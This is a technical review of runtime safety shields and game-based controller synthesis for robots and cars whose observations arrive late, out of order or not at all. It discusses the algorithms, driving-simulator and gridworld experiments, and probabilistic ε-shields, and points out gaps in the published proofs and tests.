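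SafetySynth was faster only in the stubborn 7 by 7 game, at delays of 0, 1, 2 and 4 moves. Without delay, it took 1.2 seconds there, compared with 3.6 for the incremental algorithm. A larger room slows a symbolic solver less, but each additional pending action slows it a lot. Chen and colleagues conclude that their algorithm is always faster at larger delays, which is slightly too strong given the result at 4 moves.

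The largest gaps in the table all occur at the delay where the robot first loses. In the 4 by 4 room, the incremental algorithm was about 50 times faster than the queue game at the last winnable delay and over 4,000 times faster when the delay was one move longer. Part of the reason is that DGame can stop early. Chen's log of the run at 3 moves has entries for only 7 of the 112 states with the child to move. By then DGame had found that the robot's starting position was lost. Stopping early helps a designer who wants to find the longest tolerable delay, because that search always ends with a delay that is too long. A designer who already knows that the delay is tolerable and only needs the strategy should expect the smaller gain.

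Chen and colleagues also report that the algorithm saves about 99% of the state space in the escape games, but the running times are better evidence of its efficiency. At a delay of 3, the queue game for the 4 by 4 room has 18,226 states. DGame's log lists 45 of the original 224 states as lost, which leaves 179, or about 1% of 18,226. But the 179 states do not include the pending actions, which the incremental algorithm also has to store. Even if the algorithm had found no lost states, comparing 224 with 18,226 would give a saving of 98.8%.

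All of these games were small ones that Chen and colleagues had designed themselves. They wanted to use the standard benchmarks from the competition, but the file formats made it impractical to add delays.

In all seven rooms where the child moves freely, the robot wins at a delay of 2 moves and loses at 3. It can cope with observations one round old but not two, whether the room has 16 squares or 56. Against the stubborn child, the robot also loses at 3 moves in the four smaller rooms, but in the 6 by 6 and 7 by 7 rooms it doesn't lose until the delay reaches 5.

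### How much the environment's freedom matters

Chen and colleagues also tested two games with 14 states each that differ only in two moves of the environment. In the first game, DGame found winning strategies for every delay up to 30 moves within the hour, while the queue game reached 22. In the second game, the agent loses at a delay of 3 moves.

The graphs that Chen published with DGame show why. In the first game, every environment state has exactly one move out of it, so the agent can work out the entire play in advance without observations. It can win at any delay, and the limit of 30 only reflects the time allowed for the computation. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion less directly, from their conjecture that whether the agent can win at some finite delay, which depends on the graph, determines whether it can win at all longer ones.

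The second game adds two moves from a single environment state, to c₂ and c₆, so play can now continue from there in c₂, c₃ or c₆. (This game's states are different from those of the three-state game, despite their similar names.) The agent has to play b in c₂ and may play either action in the other two, so only b is safe in all three. But b leads from c₆ to c₅, where only a is safe, and it can lead from c₂ back to c₂, where only b is safe. An agent whose observations are one round old can tell these two cases apart in time, but an agent with a delay of 3 moves can't.

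So the difficulty depends on both the length of the delay and how much the environment's choices can make the possible states differ before the agent sees the first of those choices. Designers often can't shorten the delay, but they may be able to justify a model in which the environment has fewer options, as with the stubborn child.

### Messages that arrive out of order

So far, every observation has arrived with the same delay, but delays in real networks vary. When radio messages between cars collide, the sender has to try again, so a message sent later may arrive first. After too many failed attempts, the sender stops trying and the message is lost.

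To handle messages that arrive out of order, Chen and colleagues assume that every message arrives within δ moves and has a timestamp for the moment it describes. Without timestamps, a car that receives "gap 40 m" and then "gap 44 m" can't determine whether the gap is growing or the second message is older.

When messages can arrive out of order with a maximum delay of δ, a winning strategy exists if and only if one exists for a constant delay of δ. A strategy for the constant delay can be used unchanged if the controller holds early messages back. If the state at time t arrives before t + δ, the controller stores it and releases it to the strategy at exactly t + δ, so the strategy receives every state in order and at the same age. Conversely, a network that takes exactly δ moves to deliver every message also keeps within the maximum, so an agent that can win against all networks within the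 maximum can win against this one.

The same method works for commands sent to the brakes. The controller stamps each command with the time when it should take effect, and the brakes store it until then.

Holding messages back throws away information. Suppose the maximum delay is 5 moves, the state at time 61 arrives at time 62, and the state at time 60 arrives at time 63. From time 62 on, the controller has a newer state than the one at time 60, so the effective delay for that older state is only 2. In 2018, Chen and colleagues pointed out that a probabilistic model could use the fact that messages usually arrive before the maximum delay, but they left this for later research.

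### Messages that never arrive

When messages get lost, the controller has to act on the last state it knows. Chen and colleagues assume that at each of its turns the controller knows some state that is at most 2k moves old, possibly with gaps in between. If one report is sent per round and those that get through arrive immediately, this assumption holds as long as the network never loses more than k reports in a row.

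The controller then needs a separate strategy for each possible age of its newest information. When a fresh report arrives, it uses the strategy for no delay. If the next report doesn't arrive, it switches to the strategy for a delay of 2 moves, then 4 if another is missed, and so on up to 2k. The controller can work out its actions in advance. For example, if the network can lose up to two reports in a row, the controller uses each report to plan an action for the current round and one for each of the next two, in case no new report arrives.

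A strategy for a short delay is more permissive, so it might lead the agent into a state from which it could not win once the delay increases. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict each strategy to states that the agent can still control under the maximum delay of 2k. This restriction never leaves the agent without an action, because the strategies are maximally permissive and so contain all the actions that keep the agent within those states.

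If reports are always one round old, the rover on the gravel ramp can never safely advance after its first move. Now suppose that reports arrive immediately but the network may lose one, though never two in a row. If a fresh report shows the rover at 4 m and it advances, it ends the round at 3 m or 2 m. If the next report is lost, the rover backs up, which is safe from both positions, and the report after that is certain to arrive. So the rover can safely advance whenever a fresh report shows it at 4 m.

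Chen and colleagues bring their results together in one theorem. For an even δ, these three statements are equivalent:

- The agent has a winning strategy when every observation is exactly δ moves old.
- It has one when observations carry timestamps and arrive in any order, at most δ moves late.
- It has one when, at each of its turns, it knows some state that is at most δ moves old.

The first two are also equivalent for an odd δ. A designer therefore needs to run the algorithm only once, up to the maximum delay, and can then build the strategies for all three cases from its output. The theorem only covers whether the agent can win, and the agent may still have much more freedom in the third case than in the first, as the rover shows.

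They describe the third case as a network that loses at most δ/2 messages in a row and delivers the others at most δ moves late, but losses and delays add up, so the newest state the controller knows can be more than δ moves old. With δ = 2, for example, the network might lose every second report and deliver the others one round (two moves) late. The report from round 0 then arrives in round 1, the report from round 1 never arrives, and the report from round 2 arrives in round 3. In round 2, the controller's newest information is from round 0, which makes it 4 moves old. The theorem still holds, because its proof only uses the age of the newest known state. A designer has to work out how old that state can become through losses and delays together, and choose δ accordingly.

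Commands can also get lost. Chen and colleagues have the controller send its whole plan every time, with the action for the current round and for each of the next k rounds. The brakes store the plan and follow it until a newer one arrives. But if the controller changes its plan after a new observation and the message with the change gets lost, the brakes follow the old plan, and the controller cannot determine which actions are pending. It can avoid this by fixing each action k rounds ahead and repeating it unchanged in every message until its round comes. At least one of those k + 1 messages gets through, so the agent plays exactly as it would under a constant delay of k rounds, but it gives up the extra freedom that fresh observations would have allowed.

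## The first shields for delayed observations, 2023

Cano Córdoba and colleagues built their delay-resilient shields on the table that the incremental algorithm produces. The safety guarantee follows directly from the algorithm, and most of their own theory is about how to choose a corrective action.

### The shield at run time

In each round, the shield looks up the newest observed state and the pending actions in the table. If the entry contains the agent's action, the shield passes it on. Otherwise, it sends a corrective action from the same entry. The shield then adds the action it sent to the list of pending actions. If it recorded the agent's proposal instead, then after a correction it would base its next prediction on an action that was never sent.

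The shield and the agent receive the same observations, late but in order, and the shield is designed for the longest delay. All the heavy computation happens in advance. On a poster about the work, Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe the running shield as a look-up table that adds negligible time to each decision. Speed matters because a slow shield would add to the delay.

For the blind opening rounds, Cano's thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, adds table entries that depend only on the actions sent so far.

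The thesis also extends its least-interference result to delayed observations. No correct shield whose observations are d rounds old interferes less than one built from the maximally permissive strategy for that delay. So if this shield blocks an action that a shield with current information would have allowed, the delay is the cause, and no correct shield with the same observations could have allowed the action.

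### Choosing the corrective action

An entry often contains several safe actions. All of them keep the safety guarantee, but the choice affects how soon the shield has to step in again. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose two ways of scoring states to make this choice.

- The *controllability* of a state is the longest delay under which the state is controllable, up to a cutoff that the designer sets.
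- The *robustness* of a state is the length of the shortest path from it to an unsafe state.

Because the current state is unknown, the shield averages, for each safe action, the scores of all the states the system may be in after the pending actions and that action. It then sends the action with the highest average.

For example, the rover on the gravel ramp receives observations that are one round old. The newest shows it 4 m from the edge, and the pending action is to back up. The agent proposes to advance, but the entry contains only "back up" and "stay", so the shield has to choose between them. Each move brings the rover at most a metre closer to the edge, so the robustness of a position, counted in single moves, equals its distance in metres. The cutoff for controllability is three rounds.

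| Corrective action | Possible positions afterwards (m) | Average robustness | Average controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| back up | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| stay | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3 | 3 |

The shield reverses the rover when it uses robustness, but the two actions tie when it uses controllability. From 2 m or further away, the rover can survive any delay by reversing forever, so controllability gives all these positions the highest possible score.

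Like the thesis, the table lists a position once for every way the gravel can behave, which treats every behaviour of the environment as equally likely. The shield uses the worst case to decide whether an action is safe, but an average over these behaviours to pick a replacement. A designer who knows that pedestrians usually keep walking in the same direction could weight the average to reflect this without affecting the safety guarantee. Cano leaves such weighting to future work.

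Averaging can also favor an action with a bad possible outcome. Suppose one action could lead to states with robustness 9, 9 or 1, and another to three states with robustness 6. The shield picks the first because its average is higher, although it may leave the agent one step from danger. The agent can still escape from there, but the shield will probably have to intervene again.

A single search outwards from the unsafe states computes robustness for every state, in time proportional to the size of the graph. Controllability takes more computation, because the designer has to solve the delayed game for every delay up to the cutoff, even if the shield itself needs only a short delay. The 2023 paper gives a worst-case bound of |S| to the power of the cutoff, where S is the set of states. The thesis gives a much lower bound, in which only the number of the agent's actions is raised to that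 power. For a car with three actions and a cutoff of three rounds, the exponential factor in the thesis's bound is 27, whereas the 2023 paper's bound for the same car model exceeds 10¹⁸.

### What the scores leave out

Robustness measures the distance to a collision, but not whether the agent or the environment controls the moves that lead there. A robot beside a wall in an empty room has robustness 1, because one careless move would cause a collision. But nothing else in the room moves, so the robot always knows where it is and can keep clear of the wall under any delay. The thesis proves that the gap between robustness and the delay an agent can tolerate can be arbitrarily large, using games in which the environment has only one possible move in each state.

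The opposite error is more serious for a delayed shield. For example, a long one-way tunnel could lead to the matching game, where the second player has to copy its opponent's latest digit and a wrong digit is now unsafe. An agent at the entrance is many moves from danger, so its robustness is high. But with observations even one round old, it will have to guess when it reaches the end, so its controllability is 0. Cano uses a more elaborate construction to prove that, for any delay, there are states arbitrarily far from danger that the agent still can't control under that delay.

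Controllability has a different limitation, because a state counts as controllable under a delay if even one list of pending actions leaves a safe next action. On the ramp with a delay of one round, an observation of 2 m leaves a safe action only if the rover is already backing up, whereas 4 m leaves one whatever is pending, yet both positions get the same score. The thesis concedes that the definition may look too weak, but answers that a shielded agent never reaches a combination of state and pending actions for which the entry is empty. This keeps the agent safe, but the score still reflects only the most favourable list of pending actions and ignores how many actions remain available.

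The cutoff weakens the score further. A shield built for a delay of three rounds only lets the system enter states that are controllable under that delay. If the cutoff is also three, every state the shield compares has a score of 3, so all safe actions tie. With a delay of two rounds, the only possible scores are 2 and 3. Cano Córdoba and colleagues used a cutoff of three in their gridworld tests, which included delays of up to three rounds.

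### Two driving tests

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried their shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, and say that nobody had put a shield into such a simulator before. They made CARLA's default autonomous driver more reckless and tested it at the crossing without traffic lights and at a crosswalk with pedestrians.

Each round lasts half a second. For the crossing, the model stores each car's distance from it (0 to 100 m in steps of 2 m) and speed (0 to 20 m/s in steps of 1 m/s). That makes 51 × 21 = 1,071 combinations per car and 1,071² = 1,147,041 states for two cars. With three pending actions, there are 27 possible lists of those actions and about 31 million combinations of a state and a list. At the crosswalk, the pedestrian's position replaces the second car's distance and speed.

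The table gives the time to compute a shield, in seconds, on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory.

| Delay | none | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars at a crossing | 1.5 | 13 | 48 | 167 |
| Car and pedestrian | 0.8 | 9 | 34 | 119 |

The algorithm solves the delays one after another, so the differences between neighbouring columns show roughly how long each additional round takes. These are 11.5, 35 and 119 seconds for the crossing, and 8, 25 and 85 seconds for the pedestrian. Each round takes about three times as long as the one before, as expected with three actions. If this continued, solving for a delay of 3 seconds at the crossing would take somewhat under two hours, provided the table still fitted in memory, which is acceptable because the designer runs the computation only once per model.

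At the crossing, the shield without delay brakes continuously until the danger has passed. Shields for longer delays start braking earlier and keep intervening over a longer period, but they switch on and off several times during a single approach. The other car might have accelerated since the last observation, so the shield brakes. When the next observation shows that it didn't, the shield lets the driver speed up again. But the other car might have accelerated in the most recent half-second, so the shield brakes again. Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied the positions and speeds of the cars and report that the shields avoided a collision every time, but they don't say how many runs they made.

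In the pedestrian test, too, the car started braking further away as the delay grew. A pedestrian in the model can come 1 m closer per round, so if he in fact stands still, the car probably has to start braking about 1 m sooner for each round of delay, or 3 m sooner at 1.5 seconds. A second car is harder to predict than a pedestrian, since it can change its speed as well as its position.

It is less clear how the shields chose corrective actions in these tests. The 2023 paper says that they maximised robustness. *Towards Responsible AI* repeats this but also says that at the crossing they always chose the most conservative safe action, preferring braking to coasting and coasting to accelerating. The driving results therefore don't help decide between the scores.

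### What counted as a collision

The guarantee covers only what the model marks as unsafe. In the printed definition for the crossing, a state is a collision if the two cars are equally far from the crossing. This makes sense when both cars are in the middle of it, but the definition doesn't require them to be there. The shield therefore also has to prevent two cars on different roads from being 60 m away at the same moment, which is harmless.

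The printed definition also leaves out some real collisions. Cars have length and width, so if the centre of one is in the middle of the crossing and the centre of the other is 2 m short of it, they overlap. Under the definition, this state is safe because 0 and 2 are different numbers. The definition also doesn't describe what happens after a car has passed the crossing, since the distances stop at 0. The thesis gives the same condition. The published code may define collisions more carefully, but the printed condition only roughly approximates them.

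The rule for pedestrians sets a wider margin, 5 m, but applies only when the car is moving faster than 2 m/s, so a car that hits someone at walking pace doesn't break it. In both scenarios, the proof covers only the rule, and the evidence that the cars hit nobody comes from observing the simulation.

### When the table has no answer

Cano Córdoba and colleagues mention that the shield occasionally reached states where its table allowed no action. They attribute this to discretisation errors and add that the safety rule was never broken.

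In theory, empty entries can't occur, because the algorithm removes every dead end in the model. Each one therefore shows that the simulated cars or pedestrians had done something that was impossible in the model.

Rounding makes this quite likely. A car coasting at 10 m/s covers 5 m in half a second, but the model's positions are 2 m apart, so the model must round this to 4 m or 6 m. When a car brakes or accelerates, the distance it covers in one round is never a multiple of 2 m. Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried to stay on the safe side by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking power, but this evidently didn't cover every case.

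When an entry is empty, the safety guarantee has already stopped holding. The thesis says that the shield's behaviour is undefined once the environment departs from the model. The runs stayed safe anyway, perhaps because the model had generous safety margins, but nobody had proved that they would. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports how often entries were empty, so it is unclear how much of the driving the proof covered.

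The thesis suggests that a sufficiently fine model would make these errors negligible. For the crossing, halving the distance, speed and time steps would give 101 distances and 41 speeds, or about 17 million states. A delay of 1.5 seconds would then be six rounds, with 729 possible lists of pending actions. The table would grow from 31 million entries to 12.5 billion, about 400 times as many. A fallback for empty entries, such as braking as hard as possible, would require far fewer resources but come without a proof.

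### Collecting treasure with a late view

The second experiment measures how much worse the agent does when its observations are delayed. It extends the escape game of Chen and colleagues, in which a robot has to avoid a child (the "kid" in this version). As the thesis defines it, the grid used in the runs is 9 by 9 squares, with 17 squares of wall and four dead ends, each one square wide and two deep. The kid moves one square per round. To make up for the delay, the robot can move up to two squares in a straight line or three in an L-shape, which gives it 25 actions including standing still. With a delay of three rounds, there are therefore 15,625 possible lists of pending actions, compared with 27 for the car.

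The robot collects treasures, which appear one at a time on random squares and are worth one point each, while the kid chases it with some randomness. The table shows averages over 100 plays of 2,000 rounds each. The 2023 paper has the two post-shields, and *Towards Responsible AI* adds a pre-shield. The pre-shield "intervenes" when it rules out the action the robot would otherwise have taken.

| | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 3 |
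|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures, robustness | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Treasures, controllability | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Treasures, pre-shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Interventions, robustness | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Interventions, controllability | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |
| Interventions, pre-shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |

With the robustness score, the robot collects 37% fewer treasures when observations are delayed by three rounds, and more than half of that drop comes with the first round. The shield has to keep the robot further from the place where it last saw the kid. Interventions rise by about a third but still occur in only about 6% of rounds. A few interventions are enough to keep the robot away from the square it is trying to reach, so a shield that rarely intervenes can still greatly reduce the agent's performance.

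Cano Córdoba and colleagues conclude that the two scores perform almost equally and that robustness is preferable because it takes less computation. The scores are indeed almost equal for treasures. For interventions, controllability has an advantage of 6 to 12 per play at delays of 0 to 2, but none at a delay of 3. At that delay the cutoff makes all safe actions tie, so the test gives little evidence of how controllability would perform with a higher cutoff. Raising the cutoff would take much more computation, since a fourth round multiplies the number of lists by 25. Neither publication reports how much results varied between plays, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

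The pre-shield collected the most treasure at every delay and intervened the most. This makes sense because the robot replaces a forbidden action with another one that suits its goal, so it stays closer to the kid. Both scores move the robot away from danger, whether or not the treasure is in that direction. At a delay of 0, the robot collected 15% fewer treasures with the robustness shield than with the pre-shield, but had 23% fewer interventions. That trade is worthwhile only if interventions are bad enough, as sudden braking may be for a passenger.

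### The comparison nobody made

In all of these tests, the ordinary shields, built for a delay of 0, received current observations. The experiments therefore measure how many treasures are lost and how much earlier braking starts when a shield is made resilient to delay, but not how many accidents this resilience prevents. There are also no figures for the driver or the robot without a shield.

The calculations for the rover and the car approaching a pedestrian are enough to show that an ordinary shield can fail under delay. Experiments are needed to find out how often it would fail, and it might fail only rarely where traffic is slow and margins are generous. The driving results aren't enough to determine the rate. Zero collisions is a strong result if the unshielded driver would have crashed in most runs, but if an ordinary shield would also have had none, the extra braking prevented no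 additional collisions in those runs.

A fair test would include a third shield, an ordinary one that uses the pending actions to update the agent's own position but treats everyone else's last observed position as current. Most engineers would make this correction without any theory of delayed games. In the earlier example of the car and the pedestrian, it removes 10 m of the 12 m error. The benefit of a delay-resilient shield is its improvement over this third shield, which should be larger for a fast second car than for a pedestrian.

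The fall in treasures is similarly ambiguous, because the agent also works with old observations and some of the loss may come from its own decisions. Running the agent on current observations and the shield on delayed ones would separate this effect from the shield's.

### The thesis and later work

*Towards Responsible AI* extends the incremental algorithm to shields that remember only the last m of the d pending actions. These shields need smaller tables, and the computation grows exponentially with m instead of d. The thesis also redefines robustness as the number of rounds to the nearest state outside the winning region, where the agent can no longer guarantee safety. On the ramp, this lowers the robustness of the 3 m position, because advancing and then sliding takes the rover to 1 m, which is outside the winning region.

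The thesis derives a lower bound on memory from this. A state is controllable only if its robustness is at least d − m + 1. A shield that remembers nothing (m = 0) must therefore keep the agent more than d rounds away from any lost state.

A safe strategy can exist with less memory than the bound requires, because the bound describes only what the extended algorithm can find. The algorithm assumes that a forgotten action could have been any action, including one the shield would have blocked. For a rover with observations one round old and no memory, it finds no strategy, because at 3 m the forgotten action might have been to advance. But a rover that always backs up is safe from 2 m onwards and needs no memory. An agent with an action that is always safe, such as braking on an empty road, may therefore need less memory than the formula gives.

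Cano concludes that the method isn't ready for use in today's vehicles. Besides the undefined behaviour outside the model, he cites the need for a deterministic model and the excessive caution that comes from planning for the worst case. Delay increases this caution, which could make users lose trust in the system. In a separate study of automated parking in the thesis, he used a probabilistic shield that intervenes only when the risk of hitting a pedestrian passes a threshold. This shield is less cautious but doesn't give an absolute guarantee of safety. It also doesn't deal with delay, because it maps its sensor readings to a single current state. The 2023 poster had already listed delay-resilient shields for probabilistic models as future work.

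In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) address another weakness of the driving model by building shields that enforce limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A shield needs two successive positions to calculate speed, three for acceleration and four for jerk. They prove that a shield for a limit involving k + 1 successive states must store k of them, since the candidate next state supplies the last one. They also solve the limits in increasing order, so the algorithm discards histories with an illegal speed before it considers acceleration. The incremental algorithm for delay saves work in the same way.

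In their games, the controller sees the current state before each action, so these shields complement the delay-resilient ones. A limit on jerk would be useful at the crossing, where the delayed shield brakes, releases and brakes again. But a shield that also handled delay would need past states to check the limit and pending actions to allow for the delay. To limit jerk with a delay of three rounds, it would need three past states and three pending actions, and its table would need an entry for every combination the car could reach.

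## Shields for random network delay

On a Wi-Fi link, most messages arrive quickly and a few take much longer. A shield that assumes the maximum delay for every observation restricts the agent more than necessary when messages arrive quickly. In *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification*, Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali (2023) designed a shield that accounts for the probability of each delay. It keeps the system safe with a probability that the designer chooses, whereas the delay-resilient shields of the previous section prevent every violation possible in their models.

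The robot has too little computing power to process its own camera or laser data. It sends each observation to a remote server, which works out the state of the system, chooses an action and sends it back. The shield runs on the robot and checks each action when it arrives, so the delay covers the whole round trip.

The shield's model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action. An unlikely gust of wind counts for less than a likely one in this model, whereas a safety game treats both the same.

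### Earlier models with delay

In *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) distinguished delays in receiving observations, in actions taking effect, and in collecting costs. They reduced processes with constant or random delays to processes without delay that differ only in the number of states. But their model of random delay is restrictive. As Narasimhan and colleagues describe it, the delay never shrinks from one round to the next, and decisions stop when it reaches its maximum.

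Adlakha, Lall and Goldsmith, in *Information State for Markov Decision Processes with Network Delays*, studied several connected systems, each with its own constant delay. They proved that the controller needs only a limited history of states and actions. For a single system, this is the last observed state and the pending actions, as in the queue game. Connected systems can require a longer history. Suppose water from an upper reservoir takes two hours to reach a lower one, and the controller sees the upper level at once but the lower level three hours late. To work out what has happened in the lower reservoir since the last observation, the controller needs the upper reservoir's states from up to five hours ago. The journal version, *Networked Markov Decision Processes With Delays*, also gives an explicit bound on the length of this history for systems in which actions take effect late.

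*Revisiting State Augmentation methods for Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Delays* (Nath, Baranwal and Khadilkar, 2021) allows observations to arrive out of order, and the agent uses the newest state that has reached it. If the delay exceeds the allowed maximum, the process freezes until the next observation arrives. This is possible in a simulation but not with a moving car.

Nath and colleagues also show that how much delay lowers the reward depends on how random the environment is. In their example with two states, the best average reward is p without delay and p² + (1 − p)² with a delay of one round. For p = 0.9, it falls from 0.9 to 0.82. For p = 1, there is no randomness and the delay does not lower the reward. Similarly, an agent in a safety game can cope with any delay if the environment never has more than one move.

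### A state that includes the current delay

Narasimhan and colleagues call their model a Delayed Communication Markov Decision Process. Each of its states consists of the system's last known state, the pending actions and the current delay d, measured in rounds. The model has three kinds of transition from one round to the next.

- No newer message arrives. The last known state stays the same, the latest action joins the pending ones, and the delay grows by one.
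- The answer to the current observation arrives. The last known state is now the current one, nothing is pending, and the delay is 0.
- The answer to an older observation arrives, but one newer than the last known state. The last known state moves forward, the actions that came before it drop off the list, and the new delay is between 1 and d.

A separate table gives the probability of each new delay, given the current one. The model multiplies this probability by the probability that the system moves from the old known state to the new one under the actions taken in between. If the delay changes from d to d′, the known state moves forward by d − d′ + 1 rounds. For example, suppose that in round 10 the robot knows the state from round 8, and in round 11 it learns the state from round 10. The model then adds up the probabilities of the paths through every possible state in round 9.

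The delay must have a maximum. If the designer knows this maximum but not the probability of each delay, Narasimhan and colleagues treat every observation as if it had the maximum delay. Chen and colleagues used the same worst-case method for messages that arrive out of order. With this method, the list of pending actions initially contains only actions that leave the robot where it is, such as a speed of zero.

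### Violations in skipped states

A state of this model counts as unsafe if its last known state is unsafe. When the delay falls, the last known state jumps forward, skipping the states in between. The model therefore misses a collision in a skipped state if the system is safe again by the next known state.

Suppose a robot cuts across the path of a moving obstacle. The two have a 30% chance of being in the same square in the next round, and one round later they are apart again. The report from the round of the possible collision fails to arrive half the time, and the report after it always arrives immediately. The true risk of a collision is 30%, but the model counts only collisions that appear in a report, so it calculates a risk of 15%. A shield that requires 80% safety would allow the crossing, although it is only 70% safe.

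The designer can fix this by making unsafe states absorbing, so the system can never leave one. A collision in a skipped state then still shows in the next known state. Since the delay has a maximum, the known state catches up with every round after a limited time, so the model eventually counts every violation. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then the same with and without the delay in the model. The designer has to make this change before adding the delay. Stopping the calculation at unsafe states of the delayed model would be too late, because its transitions have already skipped the collision.

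Narasimhan and colleagues do not describe such a step. In Nath and colleagues' model, the agent receives the rewards of skipped states along with the newest state, so it would still get a penalty for a collision.

The gap affects only shields for random delay, because under a constant delay the known state moves forward one round at a time and skips nothing. The gap also matters more in some tasks than in others. When one car follows another too closely, the distance usually takes several rounds to recover, so a later report will probably show it. A collision on a grid can be over after one round, so the reports may skip it. The delay was mostly 0 in the simulations of Narasimhan and colleagues, so their models probably missed few collisions, but any missed collision makes the system look safer than it is.

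### The ε-shield

Let Q(x, a) be the highest probability with which the system can stay safe forever if the agent takes action a in state x and acts as safely as possible from then on. Let V(x) be the highest Q(x, a) among the actions available in x. Given a threshold ε between 0 and 1, the ε-shield allows

- every action with Q(x, a) ≥ ε, if V(x) ≥ ε, and
- only the action with the highest Q(x, a), if V(x) < ε.

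If the agent proposes anything else, the shield replaces it with an allowed action.

The threshold limits the risk of a single action but not the total risk over many actions. Suppose the gravel under the rover slides in 1% of rounds and the rover's observations are current. If the rover advances from 3 m, it can stay safe forever unless the gravel slides in the same round. After such a slide, another will eventually carry it over the edge. Advancing from 3 m therefore has a Q of 0.99, and a shield with ε = 0.95 allows it every time the rover returns to 3 m. After 300 advances, the chance that the gravel has not slid during any of them is 5%, and in the long run the rover is certain to fall.

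So the designer cannot just set ε to the required safety probability p. (Narasimhan and colleagues write p as δ, which stands for a delay elsewhere.) Their algorithm searches for a suitable ε. It computes Q for every state and action, then raises ε from 0 towards 1 in small steps. At each step it calculates the given controller's probability of staying safe with the shield, averaged over the starting states, and it stops once this reaches p. If nobody can describe the controller in advance, as with a human operator, the algorithm assumes the least safe behaviour that the shield permits.

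For the rover and an unknown operator, every ε up to 0.99 permits an agent that is certain to fall, and every higher ε keeps all agents completely safe. A designer who requires 95% safety therefore gets a shield that never allows advancing from 3 m, although five such advances would keep the total risk just below 5%.

### Why the search succeeds

Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the search always finds a suitable ε, provided that p is no higher than the best safety achievable from the starting states. Raising ε only removes actions, so the least safe behaviour that the shield permits never becomes less safe. At ε = 1, only the safest actions remain, so this behaviour is as safe as possible. Its safety therefore reaches p at some ε no greater than 1, and the real controller is at least as safe as this behaviour.

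The paper leaves out the argument for its claim about ε = 1. If the agent always takes an action with the highest Q, V stays the same on average from round to round. V is 0 once a violation has happened and never exceeds 1. So if V is 0.97 at the start, its average after any number of rounds is still 0.97, which is possible only if at least 97% of the runs have had no violation.

Earlier probabilistic shields had no such search. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that a threshold applied to each action separately does not bound the total risk. It also proves that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, some systems have no shield that can enforce the limit without interfering with at least one safe agent.

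The proof uses a system much like a coin toss. After either result, the agent can choose a harmless action or a fatal one, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. An agent that takes the fatal action after only one of the two results stays within the limit, but an agent that takes it after both does not. When the coin shows heads and the agent proposes the fatal action, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done after tails, so it must either block a safe agent or let an unsafe one through.

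Narasimhan and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by giving the algorithm the controller in advance, so it can calculate both branches. A controller that is reckless only after heads passes at ε = 0 without interference. But if the controller is reckless after both heads and tails, the shield blocks both fatal actions at every ε above 0, although blocking one would be enough. They call their shield minimally intrusive, and it does replace only actions outside its allowed set, but it can still intervene more often than is necessary to meet the safety requirement.

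In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) solve the coin-toss problem with a shield that keeps a budget for the remaining risk. With each action, the agent declares how much risk it wants available in each possible next state, and the shield checks that the average does not exceed the current budget. In the coin toss, the agent can reserve all the risk for heads and none for tails. On the ramp, a rover with a budget of 5% could advance from 3 m five times before the shield stopped it. The drawback is that the shield must remember the budget and the agent must learn to use it.

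### Reaching a goal safely

Narasimhan and colleagues also apply the method to tasks in which the robot must reach a goal without a violation on the way. Q and V then stand for the highest probability of success. The researchers suggest the method works here because both kinds of task reduce to questions about reaching certain states, but the proof does not fully apply to these tasks.

Suppose a robot has to cross an empty room to reach a goal. Moving towards the goal and staying put both have a Q of 1, because a robot that stays put can still set off in the next round. Even at ε = 1, the shield therefore allows both actions in every round, so an agent can stay put forever. This agent always takes an action with the highest Q, but its chance of reaching the goal is 0. V stays the same on average, but for this kind of task that shows only that the robot has not failed yet.

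The algorithm may therefore test every ε up to 1 without reaching p. As printed, it then returns the shield it started with, which allows every action. Whether this happens depends on the controller. If the controller makes steady progress, the algorithm calculates the controller's success rate directly, and the guarantee is sound for any ε that passes this test. If a human operator is in charge, the algorithm has to assume the least successful behaviour, which is to put the task off forever wherever possible.

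A deadline would remove the tie. If the robot must arrive within 50 rounds, waiting eventually lowers its chance of success, and always choosing the action with the highest Q achieves the best possible result. But the state must then include the number of rounds left, which makes the model about 50 times as large. The model must also treat the goal the same way as the unsafe states, because it could otherwise fail to count a robot that passes through the goal in a skipped round.

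### The number of states

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the method on a car following another car and on a robot in an 8-by-8 grid. The times in the table are for calculating Q.

| | No delay | Constant, 1 round | Constant, 2 rounds | Constant, 3 rounds | Random, up to 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following, states | 484 | 2,420 | 12,100 | 60,500 | 75,504 |
| Car-following, seconds | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.30 | 2.2 | 34 |
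| Gridworld, states | 8,192 | 40,960 | 204,800 | 1,024,000 | 1,277,952 |
| Gridworld, seconds | 1.7 | 20 | 176 | 1,424 | 3,957 |

Each round of constant delay multiplies the number of states by five, which fits a model with five actions. With three rounds of delay, there are 5³ = 125 possible lists of pending actions, so the car-following model has 484 × 125 = 60,500 states. Under random delay, the list can have any length from 0 to 3, which raises the total to 484 × (1 + 5 + 25 + 125) = 484 × 156 = 75,504 states. The same factor of 156 gives the gridworld's 1,277,952 states.

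Narasimhan and colleagues' general formula for the order of growth would give the car-following model 418,176 states. The formula also counts combinations that cannot occur, such as a list of two pending actions with a delay of three rounds.

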